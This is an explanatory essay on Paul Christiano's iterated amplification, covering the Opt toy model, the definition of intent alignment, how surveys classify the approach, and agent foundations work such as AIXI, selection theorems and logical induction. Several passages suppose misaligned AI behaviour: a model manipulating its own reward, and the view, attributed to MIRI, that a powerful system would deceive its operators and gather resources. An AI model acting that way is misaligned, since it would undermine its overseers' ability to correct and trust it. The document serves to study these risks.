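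The commenter replied that people can easily show that a toaster has no influence on their reasoning, and can check the answers of a program that solves logic puzzles. This seems to me the weak point of the analogy, because anyone can check whether a toaster does its job, but iterated amplification is meant to answer questions that no person can check directly. Christiano's weaker requirement removes the need to predict where human reflection would end up, but he still needs evidence that the opaque parts don't quietly steer that reflection.

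### From an arbitrary AI to an aligned one

Christiano has described his goal as finding a way to transform an arbitrary AI into an aligned one. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) starts with a "benchmark" AI, which may be dangerous, and its ingredients. The task is to build an aligned analogue that is nearly as efficient, using a method that keeps working as the ingredients improve, and this problem is different for each possible AI.

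In Christiano's more careful version of the goal, the input is a research programme rather than a finished AI. A general recipe uses the programme's hardware, class of models and optimisation algorithms to build a different, harmless AI that can compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have built. The extra work should grow more slowly than the effort that goes into the programme. Christiano gave this version because the literal goal looks impossible; a commenter had objected that no single transformation could turn every AI into an equally efficient aligned one with a small, fixed amount of work.

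He expects such recipes to exist for some programmes but not others. A clear demonstration that a programme has no recipe would also be useful, because he thinks he could then persuade people to treat that programme with care.

The commenter objected that even if techniques A and B each have a recipe, a developer might combine them into an unaligned AI that no aligned AI can match. Christiano's answer was to get A working, then B, then the combination, starting with the combinations that developers seem most likely to use. He expected most combinations to be manageable once the parts were, but some to bring new problems. This makes the "transformation" a long series of separate engineering projects, and success with one learner is only weak evidence of success with the next.

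Taylor describes the general approach as looking at a system that would do something bad and building an equally powerful one that would do something good. This assumes that how a system gains influence can be separated from what it eventually does with it. She thinks this assumption is roughly right for fully automated systems but wrong for systems that include humans, because power can corrupt people. Her objection also applies to iterated amplification, because a human's judgment shapes every answer that X learns from.

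### A test with an ideal optimiser

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano strips machine learning down to a single ability and asks whether that is enough to build an aligned AI. He imagines a magic box called Opt. Its input is a program $U$ that gives a score to every string of $n$ bits, and its output is the string with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{Opt}(U) = \underset{x \in \{0,1\}^n}{\arg\max}\; U(x).$$

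Opt takes only $n$ times as long as scoring one string, whereas trying every string takes $2^n$ evaluations. For $n = 40$, Opt takes as long as 40 evaluations, compared with about 1.1 trillion for trying every string. Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can search for programs that do well at a task, which is roughly what machine learning does. No real algorithm could be this fast for every $U$, so a developer who wants to keep up with a rival using Opt has to use Opt as it is.

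A developer can build an unaligned AI with only two calls to Opt. The developer collects data from many sensors, including a channel that delivers rewards. The first call finds a program $M$ that predicts the data well. The second finds a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with $M$. If $\pi$ plans far ahead, it may become good at gaining influence in the world to get more reward.

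Christiano wants an aligned AI that is as good at gaining influence as an unaligned one, but that uses its influence to give people security and time to reflect, and stays responsive to their instructions. He hopes to find a second policy, $\pi^+$, that answers questions using all the knowledge encoded in $\pi$, so that people can ask it what to do. $\pi^+$ should need at most a constant factor more resources than $\pi$.

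He would usually train such a policy by iterated amplification, but Opt needs one fixed objective, and iterated amplification has a new one in every round. If $X_t$ is the model after round $t$, its objective depends on the model before it:

$$U_t(x) = \text{score of } x \text{ according to } \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_{t-1}), \qquad X_t = \mathrm{Opt}(U_t).$$

Nobody can compute $U_2$ until Opt has found $X_1$, so ten rounds take ten calls to Opt, while the unaligned AI needs two. The developer can't combine the rounds into one call, because $U$ would then have to call Opt itself, and Opt accepts only ordinary programs.

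In terms of computational complexity, Opt can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Christiano agreed with a commenter that iterated amplification and debate correspond to something higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that begins with P and NP. Problems higher in the series alternate more times between "there is" and "for every", as when a chess player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move.

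The repeated calls might be affordable if the early models were small. If each model has half as many bits as the next, the costs add up to

$$n + \frac{n}{2} + \frac{n}{4} + \dots < 2n,$$

or less than twice the cost of the last call, assuming that one evaluation costs the same in every round. Christiano mentioned this possibility but thought a solution for Opt would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

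### Why local search is different

Neural networks don't learn by jumping straight to the best possible program. Gradient descent is a form of local search, which starts from the current model and changes it slightly. With parameters $\theta_t$ and a small step size $\eta$, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta)\big|_{\theta = \theta_t},$$

where $J_t$ is the score that the overseer gives with the help of the current model. That model already exists, so using it to define the next objective doesn't require another full training run. There is then no need for separate generations of models. One model improves continuously, and its objective changes along with it.

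A commenter asked how the developer would know whether a step that improves the model's answers also makes it worse at helping the overseer. Christiano suggested training on a mixture, with perhaps half the weight on the task people care about and half on the subtasks that come up in evaluating it. He acknowledged that the subtasks change during training, and that learning the task and subtasks together must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

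Using a single model also creates a loop in which a model that manipulates its reward could help define a reward that favours more manipulation. Christiano proposed that the overseer either work without the model's help some of the time or consult an older version of it. Both remedies partly bring back the separate generations. He noted that training separate generations needn't take prohibitively long, even in ordinary training. If each generation takes a fifth as long to train as the next, the total training time is $1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \dots = 1.25$ times that of the final generation.

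The scheme therefore does not treat the learning algorithm entirely as a black box. Iterated amplification needs a learner that improves gradually from a usable current model, or one whose early generations take little compute to train. This requirement constrains the course of training but does not constrain how the model thinks. Gradient descent meets it, which helps explain why the scheme suits neural networks better than it suits Opt.

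Christiano said a proof that Opt can't be aligned would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, since local search may well be easier to align. But a single step of local search is much like generating several options and picking the best, so he thought it would be surprising if people could align one and not the other. He thought the long sequence of steps might make the difference.

Opt does have one advantage for safety. A developer with a finished policy and a program that recognises bad behaviour can use Opt to search for any input on which the policy behaves badly, and can refuse to run the policy if there is one. This check depends on the program, which is hard to write for the same reason that the policy was hard to supervise.

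### Parts that nobody trained

Iterated amplification applies to components that learn. Cotra's summary expresses the hope that training every learned component this way would keep the whole AI aligned, provided that any other components, such as search or logic, also preserve alignment. This condition is demanding because of Goodhart's law. For example, a hand-written search that picks transit plans by a learned model's scores can find a strange plan that the model badly overrates, even if the model is reliable on ordinary plans.

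Taylor made this limit one of her main criticisms of ALBA. In her view, ALBA could match a rival system only in abilities the rival gets from learning. These include recognising objects, where there is feedback on whether the answer is right, but not philosophy, where the human giving feedback needs some other way of working out what to say. She listed several ways to build a powerful AI that a theory of learning wouldn't explain: copying the organisation of the brain, running natural selection in one large simulated world, or programming a system according to a good theory of reasoning.

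Christiano agreed that learning isn't the only driver of AI, but gave reasons to start with it. Learning was already the dominant component of powerful systems, it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion, and he got stuck on it when he tried to analyse the alternatives. He also thought developers might build an entire AI from learning alone. At the time he called this the most likely possibility, though not a particularly likely one.

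He was less consistent about planning. He said in one discussion that search and planning could be added to ALBA in a straightforward way, but in a March 2017 essay he called reinforcement learning with extensive planning a likely sticking point for the whole programme. Both statements can be true if a planner is easy to attach but hard to keep aligned, in which case "straightforward" applies only to attaching it. He found it hard even to say what a useful technique for logic would look like.

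### Black-box testing of finished models

The term "black box" also appears in AI testing. In a black-box evaluation, testers give a finished model various inputs and judge its outputs without examining its internal calculations. Iterated amplification uses the learner as a black box while building the model, which doesn't determine how the finished model is tested. A developer could train a model by iterated amplification and then study its internals closely, or train one by another method and test only its behaviour.

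The original loop treats the trained model as a black box, but recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, aims to replace black-box evaluation with something that uses a model's internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a hoped-for pipeline in which researchers would watch training to detect structure as it forms in the model, use that structure to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

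Critics have also used the term for a method of design. *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* describes a "black-box approach to design", in which people build an evaluation procedure and then rely on a search to find a policy that does well on it. It argues that Christiano's own later work gives a general and compelling case against this approach. A commenter questioned how sharply one can separate design from search, since AlphaZero combines a designed tree search with a learned network, and many proposals for building AGI from machine learning would be similar hybrids. Iterated amplification is also a hybrid, because people design how the overseer and the copies of X work together, and gradient descent finds the model that imitates them.

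## Why is it classed as alignment research and not agency research?

Iterated amplification has no theory of what an agent is. Agency research, usually called agent foundations, looks for one by studying what agents are and how goals, beliefs and planning work inside them. Dividing the field into alignment and agency research is not standard. Many people who work on agent foundations say they are doing alignment research, and Christiano has mostly agreed.

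### Telling the two apart

Alignment research and agency research differ in the question they address, what would count as an answer, and how a new learning algorithm affects the work.

| | Alignment research | Agency research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can people make an AI system of given ability try to do what they want? | What is an agent, and how do its goals, beliefs and planning work? |
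| What counts as an answer | A method that developers can use, with evidence that it works | A definition or theorem that fits the known examples |
| When a new learning algorithm arrives | Developers apply the method to it and test the result again | The theory should already cover it, if its assumptions hold |

*My research agenda in agent foundations*, by the independent researcher Alex Altair, is a clear example of agency research. Altair is looking for a formal definition of optimisation, which is roughly the process of steering a system into a small part of the range of states it could be in. He also wants a way to measure how much a system optimises and for what. A good definition has to give sensible results for examples including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution, and humans. He doesn't plan to train neural networks, and he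 is unsure what role experiments have in the field.

Iterated amplification is classed as alignment research because it proposes a way to get a training signal for tasks that nobody can judge. The method is a loop that developers can run. It could succeed without anyone learning what an agent is, and a complete theory of agency wouldn't be enough for a developer to work out how to score, for example, a transit plan.

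Both kinds of work can remain useful after today's learning algorithms are replaced. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer can swap a suitable new learner into the loop but then has to test the trained model again. A correct definition of an optimiser should apply to the new system from the start, but researchers still have to show that the system meets the definition's conditions.

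Findings about how one type of network works inside are more likely to stop applying if AI systems change. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, describes an agenda motivated by the worry that tools for reading and steering today's networks won't transfer to AI that runs on very different hardware.

### What Christiano means by "aligned"

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident, and still be aligned.

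Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned because the assistant is trying to do "what the operator wants" (*de dicto*), even though the operator doesn't actually want apples (*de re*). Teaching the assistant about the oranges would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one, since Christiano uses the word only for motives, not for knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same property.

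On this definition, the amplification step adds ability but not alignment. A person with ten copies of X can answer harder questions than X can, but isn't trying any harder to help. The scheme counts as alignment research because it also claims that a helpful motive carries over from one model to the next. At the start, X has no such motive. Christiano remarks that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it can't recognise or communicate with its operator, and a randomly initialised X can't do either. Any motive to help has to come from training on the human's own work.

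Christiano also calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody knows quite how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a trained system wants whatever its training objective rewards, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and yet people don't generally set out to maximise it. By the same reasoning, training X to match the overseer's answers doesn't settle what X is trying to do.

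This makes the border between the two fields less clear than the table suggests. Iterated amplification belongs to alignment research, but the definition of alignment depends on the notion of "trying", which agency researchers are still working out. One of Altair's questions is how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an optimiser or an agent. An answer would make it much easier to say what "trying" means for a neural network.

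### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, restated the definition as dividing the whole problem into motivation (is the AI trying to help?) and competence (is it able to?). Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, thought this was a good explanation but objected that it moves some urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", where they look less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

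Dai also worried that well-meaning AI systems could corrupt human values by accident. They might give people so much power so quickly that people's moral development can't keep up, or invent something far more addictive than video games. They might also try to help with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people work out their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai doubted that this was enough, because what counts as irreversible depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that every resource not spent on stopping space colonisation is a permanent loss. If an AI is very unsure what people value, almost any action could be irreversible under some values it has to take seriously.

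Christiano took back part of what he had written. The essay had given the lower urgency of these other problems as a reason to prefer the narrow definition, and he agreed that it's bad to set research priorities by choosing a definition. He still thought alignment was more urgent, and gave rough numbers. He put the chance that AI will be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future. This works out at

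$$\frac{1}{3} \times 20\% \div 20 \text{ years} \approx 0.33\% \text{ per year.}$$

He guessed that other ways of influencing how society's values develop were perhaps a tenth as cost-effective. These are one person's guesses, and he said that the case was quantitative and depended on the facts, with no simple argument behind it. A reader who estimates the damage from corrupted values to be ten times higher would end up closer to Dai's view.

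Iterated amplification is vulnerable to Dai's problem because the overseer's values influence X through how the overseer combines subanswers. If copies of X give the overseer a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, the overseer will write a mistaken answer and X will learn it. X could still be trying to do what the overseer wants, so it could still be aligned by the narrow definition.

### A word with several owners

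Christiano originally called his subject "the AI control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That term covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure computer. He switched to "alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it, and used it to mean avoiding the difference in preferences.

Dai argued that MIRI had been using "alignment" more broadly. Arbital, a website that explained many of MIRI's ideas, defined AI alignment as the whole topic of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. Christiano asked whether this included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions also lead to better outcomes. If it did, he said, the definition failed to distinguish alignment from capability. Dai thought it included at least the predictions where a mistake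 could be catastrophic.

According to a later account from MIRI's side, MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had introduced "AI alignment" to replace "Friendly AI", which sounded as if the only problem was giving an AI good values. Russell and Christiano then took the term to refer to an AI's intentions. The account recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. Christiano has also used the term in a sense much closer to MIRI's. An undated note on research funding in *AI alignment topics* defines it as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests.

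None of these definitions excludes agency research from alignment. The broad ones easily include it, and Christiano told Dai that essentially all of MIRI's work seemed to fit the narrow one in practice. Since "alignment" covers both iterated amplification and agent foundations, any case for classing them separately has to be based on the kind of question and answer involved.

### How surveys sort the field

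Recent surveys generally put IDA under scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't directly evaluate. A 2025 taxonomy of technical AI safety lists it there with debate, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The taxonomy puts agent foundations in a separate group, alongside formal verification and program synthesis. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also places IDA under scalable oversight, as a broader template for the idea.

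*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this method "amplified oversight" and puts it under "Training an aligned model". The aim is a training signal as good as a human could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. The method breaks a question into smaller ones, and the survey presents people's ability to supervise these as a hypothesis.

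Arb Research's 2025 review puts agent foundations under "Theory" and describes its goal as a rigorous understanding of what it means for agents to be aligned, whatever they are made of, which could eventually lead to safe designs. So the review separates the methods but gives agency research an alignment goal. "Theory" also includes the attempt to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave, which Christiano's later organisation, ARC, pursues. Dividing the field into theory and training methods would therefore put Christiano's own work on both sides.

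Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed a way of classifying research that almost reverses the two-way label. He thinks it's very hard to classify research by its effects, because important discoveries tend to be useful for many things. He instead uses two scales, one running from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, and the other from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of cognition. He defines alignment research as work near the corner where people study cognition to prevent the worst behaviour, and places capabilities research at the opposite corner.

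IDA does poorly on the second scale because it treats the model's thinking as a black box. Agent foundations does well because it studies how agents think. Agency research would therefore be a more central example of alignment research than IDA under Ngo's definition. IDA may do better on the first scale. One researcher who replied to Ngo cited some of Christiano's work as an example of research that aims to be robust but isn't yet precise.

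Another commenter preferred to define alignment research by its purpose, as work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. This gives something close to the two-way label. IDA qualifies, while studying neural networks just to understand how they work counts as basic science. Ngo replied that many researchers in agent foundations simply want to understand how agency works, and that under this definition readers couldn't tell whether a paper was alignment research without learning the motives behind it. He also worried that grants would go to people who profess the right motives. The tests in the table avoid this problem because they classify research by its question and answer, not by the researcher's motives.

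### It also makes AI more capable

If iterated amplification works, it produces a model that can do things the previous one couldn't. Surveys often mention this as a benefit. *Expert Survey* (2025) calls IDA "an alignment approach" and credits it with improving performance over time. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) considers it an advantage over debate that the scheme directly builds strong AI systems with alignment already integrated.

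*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* goes further and argues that the stronger AI is aligned because all its abilities and behaviour come from human supervision. This doesn't follow, because the human supervises the answers X learns from, not the procedure X uses to reach its own answers.

Capability is hard to remove from the scheme because the overseer has to understand what they are judging. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. Amplification is meant to let the overseer evaluate the argument, and an overseer who can do that can also train an AI that is better at physics.

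The same loop could be useful to a developer with no interest in alignment. Expert iteration, for instance, trains a system to play Hex in nearly the same way. A training signal for economic policy or network security would be commercially valuable even to a company that used it carelessly.

Christiano's funding note says he wanted to fund "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. This suggests a more useful standard than whether research raises capability at all. Whether IDA meets it depends on what developers would do without IDA. If they would soon reach the same abilities by rewarding a proxy, IDA adds little capability and may replace a dangerous method with a safer one. If IDA can train AI to do tasks that no other method can, it adds a great deal of capability. Ngo leans towards the second view. He expects scalable oversight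 to help capabilities more than agent foundations does, and says that someone who strongly dislikes making AI more capable might have reason to switch from scalable oversight to agent foundations.

### Who separates alignment from agency?

Altair describes his own work as "AI alignment research in agent foundations". John Wentworth, another independent researcher, writes about alignment and agency as a single field in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. In *The Plan*, his first step for AI alignment is to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency".

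Some people separate alignment research from agency research. One forum writer argues that agent foundations grew out of the alignment community and is motivated by alignment, but shouldn't be about answering alignment questions directly. The writer compares it to climate science. Most climate scientists probably want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is studying how the climate works, and it would be odd for a journal to reject a paper because it didn't help to reduce emissions. On this view, how stable an agent's goals are is a question for agent foundations, while what humans want and how to get an AI to imitate a human are questions for another field. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a human with helpers, so it belongs to that other field.

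## How does it differ from theories that explain how agents work?

Agency researchers want to explain what a thing must be like inside to pursue goals well, whether it is a neural network, a bacterium, or an ideal reasoner that exists only in mathematics. Iterated amplification does not provide this explanation.

### Agents that are part of their world

The best-known programme, agent foundations, began at MIRI, whose researchers also called it highly reliable agent design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets out the aim of finding an agent architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Such an architecture would be safe only if somebody also gave it the right objectives.

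The researchers could compare real agents with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI rules out environments that conflict with what it has observed, then takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

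AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. It sends actions in and gets observations back, and nothing in the world can copy it, damage it or predict it. Real agents are part of their surroundings, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains one problem this causes for the theory. AIXI is more powerful than any of the environments it considers, so those environments don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. The proofs that AIXI learns well assume that the true world is one of the environments it considers, so they don't apply to that world.

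Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) lists its main topics. Logical uncertainty concerns a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out everything its beliefs imply. Work on world models studies how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or instructs a successor, which may be smarter than it is, and wants that successor to keep the agent's goals. Subsystem alignment is about stopping the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

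Decision theory is also on the list, because an embedded agent may meet others that reason as it does. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will always see defecting as better, so both defect and get 1 point. A copy that treats its choice as the output of a program they both run compares only 3 with 1, so it cooperates. MIRI's functional decision theory formalises the second approach. Rice and Manheim note that academic philosophers mostly compare two older theories instead.

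Iterated amplification runs into some of the same problems. Every round involves delegation, because a person and the current model train a successor that can do more than either of them. MIRI's researchers looked for a theorem that would establish when a successor can be trusted, while Christiano relies on a human who checks the successor's training data with help from the previous model.

### What selection produces

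John Wentworth thinks MIRI asked questions that were too narrow, because its researchers had a particular kind of AI in mind. His example is the problem of tiling agents, which build copies of themselves. MIRI set this up as one proof system proving things about the next. Wentworth sees it as a baseline model of evolution, and says nobody who wanted to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would begin with proofs. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, replied that the programme had been about agency in general all along. He told Wentworth to count MIRI's slow progress as evidence about his own prospects, at least as much as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's exact problem for half as long. (By Garrabrant's estimate, only about four people a year had been doing this work publicly.)

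Wentworth proposed selection theorems in September 2021. A selection theorem would establish what internal structure a system must have if a process such as natural selection or gradient descent selected it for performing well. These processes tend to find designs that occupy a large region of the search space and keep working when the environment changes a little. Wentworth suspects this is why organisms and trained networks so often consist of separate modules, but he regards the existing arguments as informal.

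His other main subject is natural abstractions, the idea that different minds in the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this precise. Take two long runs of flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from one biased coin, and let $\lambda$ be the bias. Once you know the bias, neither run tells you anything more about the other:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

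You can also estimate the bias well from either run alone. A natural latent is a variable that has both properties, at least approximately. Two agents that divide up the world differently can use such variables as shared words, because each agent can provably translate the other's version. They still have to work out which words refer to which parts of the world.

In iterated amplification, the model learns concepts from the overseer's questions and answers, and nobody checks whether it represents "harm" or "honest" as the overseer does. With a working theory of natural abstractions, researchers would know which concepts they could expect to find in the model. Wentworth hopes to use such a theory to build a tool that measures the concepts in any trained system.

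### Does acting like an agent mean being built like one?

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question matters for any system tested only from outside. *Behavior versus structure* points out that good behaviour on some inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others, whereas a system with the structure of an agent will keep acting like one in new situations.

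Altair led a small team working on the agent structure problem in early 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he takes "agent structure" to mean three parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict what each action would do, and a representation of values used to pick the best outcome. A system can act like an agent without having any of these parts. The obvious example is a giant look-up table that lists the right action for every possible history.

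Altair's proposal goes roughly as follows:

1. Run every policy in every environment of some varied class for $t$ steps, and give each policy an overall score.
2. Throw out the policies that score below $p$.
3. Throw out those whose descriptions are longer than some limit $\ell$.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

The size limit in step 3 rules out the look-up table. With only two possible observations at each step, a table covering histories of 50 steps needs over a quadrillion rows, whereas a program that models the world could be short. If the limit is too strict, though, it also rules out real agents. The class of environments also has to be varied, because a policy can succeed in a narrow class without planning. For example, following the left wall always leads out of a maze without loops.

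If $s(\pi)$ measures how agent-like the policy $\pi$ is inside, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent, the hoped-for theorem has the form

$$s(\pi) \ge f(\ell, t, p),$$

where $f$ rises as the runs get longer, the required score gets higher and the descriptions get shorter. Altair says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because he hasn't defined most of the terms, including $s$. He also keeps agent and environment separate, which sets aside the embedded problems. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

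Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove a result about one of Altair's three parts in *General agents contain world models*. They study agents that receive a goal and choose actions to reach it, such as a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The goals can be chains of up to $n$ subgoals, and the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the full state.

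Their proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. If a competent robot goes to look for the engineer, then the repair was probably the worse bet. By offering many such choices and watching which option the agent takes, an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

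For an event with $P = 0.5$, the estimate of $P$ recovered from a perfect agent's choices is off by at most 0.1 if the agent can handle chains of 51 subgoals. An agent that does half as well as the best possible gives the same accuracy if it can handle 101. So even a fairly unreliable agent must contain a lot of information about its world if it can carry out long plans. Richens and colleagues found an exception for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their first action. Nobody can recover a useful world model from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

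This theory describes what is inside an agent, but the method needs only the agent's choices. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained, so it would cover a system trained by iterated amplification if that system pursued long chains of goals. Its implications are less clear for a model that just answers one question at a time, which may be closer to the exception. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent has a planner or a representation of values, and values matter most for alignment.

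### Where this work stands in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers extend these results. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) argues in the style of Wentworth's selection theorems, and shows that an agent that does well on average across certain families of prediction tasks must keep track of the differences those tasks depend on. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) derives what an agent must hold in memory if it sees only its own history and has to infer how its surroundings work. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a formal model of embedded agents in which the environment is a universal computer and the agent is one of the things it computes.

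Others have started to test such ideas on language models. An agent in a grid world can miss its target even when its moves make sense given its mistaken map of the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes the agent's map from the model's internal activity before evaluating its moves.

The study of how agents work is still a small field. The *Theory* page of Arb Research's 2025 review lists ten papers under agent foundations, ten under natural abstractions and four under tiling agents. It lists six more under the learning-theoretic agenda, which looks for one mathematical theory that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for them to be aligned.

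Progress is also hard to judge. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair expected to need about three years before he had material for a paper. One commenter thought the work was probably important but worried that nobody would know whether it was making progress. Another replied that fast feedback can push researchers towards easy problems, and that Einstein spent about ten years on his puzzle about light before he had a theory to publish. Other researchers can check the proofs of the new theorems, which eases this worry a little, but the theorems establish much more about world models than about goals.

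### Taylor's account of the disagreement

Christiano and MIRI argued for years over which kind of work to do. Early in 2017 Taylor, who was then at MIRI, wrote one account of the disagreement and another of the reasons for MIRI's theoretical work. She used "MIRI view" to mean the shared opinions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions both accounts.

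She describes the choice as between "messy" AGI, which developers find by gradient descent or brute-force search, and "principled" AGI, which they design from a theory. For example, they might build a reasoner on the rules of probability.

The two sides agree on why AI is dangerous. Both think that a very intelligent system could have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that by default it would gather resources and deceive its operators to pursue that goal. They also agree that maximizing almost any simple objective gives strange and bad results, and that patching one of these usually leads to another.

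MIRI's researchers think that when a question about the mind seems hopelessly confusing, it usually helps to ask what algorithm would produce the confusion. Taylor gives minimax as an example of a successful explanation. A minimax chess program looks for the move whose worst outcome is least bad, much as a person does when thinking "if I go there, she'll take my bishop". Its designers know why it makes each move. If people understood intelligence this well, they could say why an AI was helping them. Until they do, MIRI's researchers are suspicious of any claim that an AI is aligned.

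Taylor lists several of Christiano's intuitions. In Christiano's experience, most technical problems either have a solution or have a good reason why they don't, so he looks for a method that works with today's techniques and keeps going until he reaches a fundamental obstacle. Safety researchers are a small share of all AI researchers, so he doesn't expect them to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. He also suspects that the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology, since learned systems have often beaten systems built on neat rules. He doubts that problems like decision theory are obstacles, because people help each other without having a decision theory.

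Taylor's second account makes the dispute more precise by distinguishing top-level reasoning, which the designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and nobody understands. In the Go program AlphaGo, the tree search is top-level reasoning, and whatever the neural network does to pick promising moves is subsystem reasoning. In iterated amplification, the top level consists of the loop, gradient descent and the written transcripts. Everything that makes X good at answering questions is in a subsystem.

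In Taylor's account, MIRI worries that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. If nobody has a theory of how to do this well, a subsystem will end up doing it, probably with a goal that people didn't choose. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the account, was most sceptical of the first claim. He thought such systems might reason about consequences only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does with moves on a board.

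Soares clarified that he thinks developers could build a powerful AI without first understanding good reasoning, and that he would worry less if they couldn't. He thinks good reasoning has a short description, and that people who know it could build systems that reason in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". The success of deep learning doesn't refute his view, because he expected that people could build capable systems without understanding them.

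### One case: judging unproved mathematics

A system can't use ordinary probability theory to estimate how likely an unproved mathematical claim is to be true. The theory gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, so a reasoner who obeyed it could never be 60% sure of a conjecture. Mathematicians are often unsure of conjectures, and any machine with limited computing time will be too.

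MIRI's researchers looked for rules that such a reasoner should follow. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues found a candidate, called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. For each claim, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices are good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

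Suppose the reasoner prices every claim of the form "the $n$th digit of π is 7" at 0.20, and about a tenth of these claims turn out to be true. A trader who sells the reasoner a ticket on each claim takes in 0.20 and pays out 0.10 on average. The trader can do this forever, so the reasoner has to lower its price towards 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that sets prices no trader can exploit forever in this way, though it is far too slow to use. MIRI counted logical induction as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the five big open problems it had named for its research.

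In the machine learning approach, a developer collects claims that people have proved or refuted, hides the results, and trains a network to predict them. The network may become very accurate without anybody deciding what it means for a conjecture to be 60% likely. On the MIRI view, as Taylor explains it, the developer has put the confusion about logical uncertainty inside the black box of "what this neural net learns to do", and so gets good predictions without understanding the problem any better.

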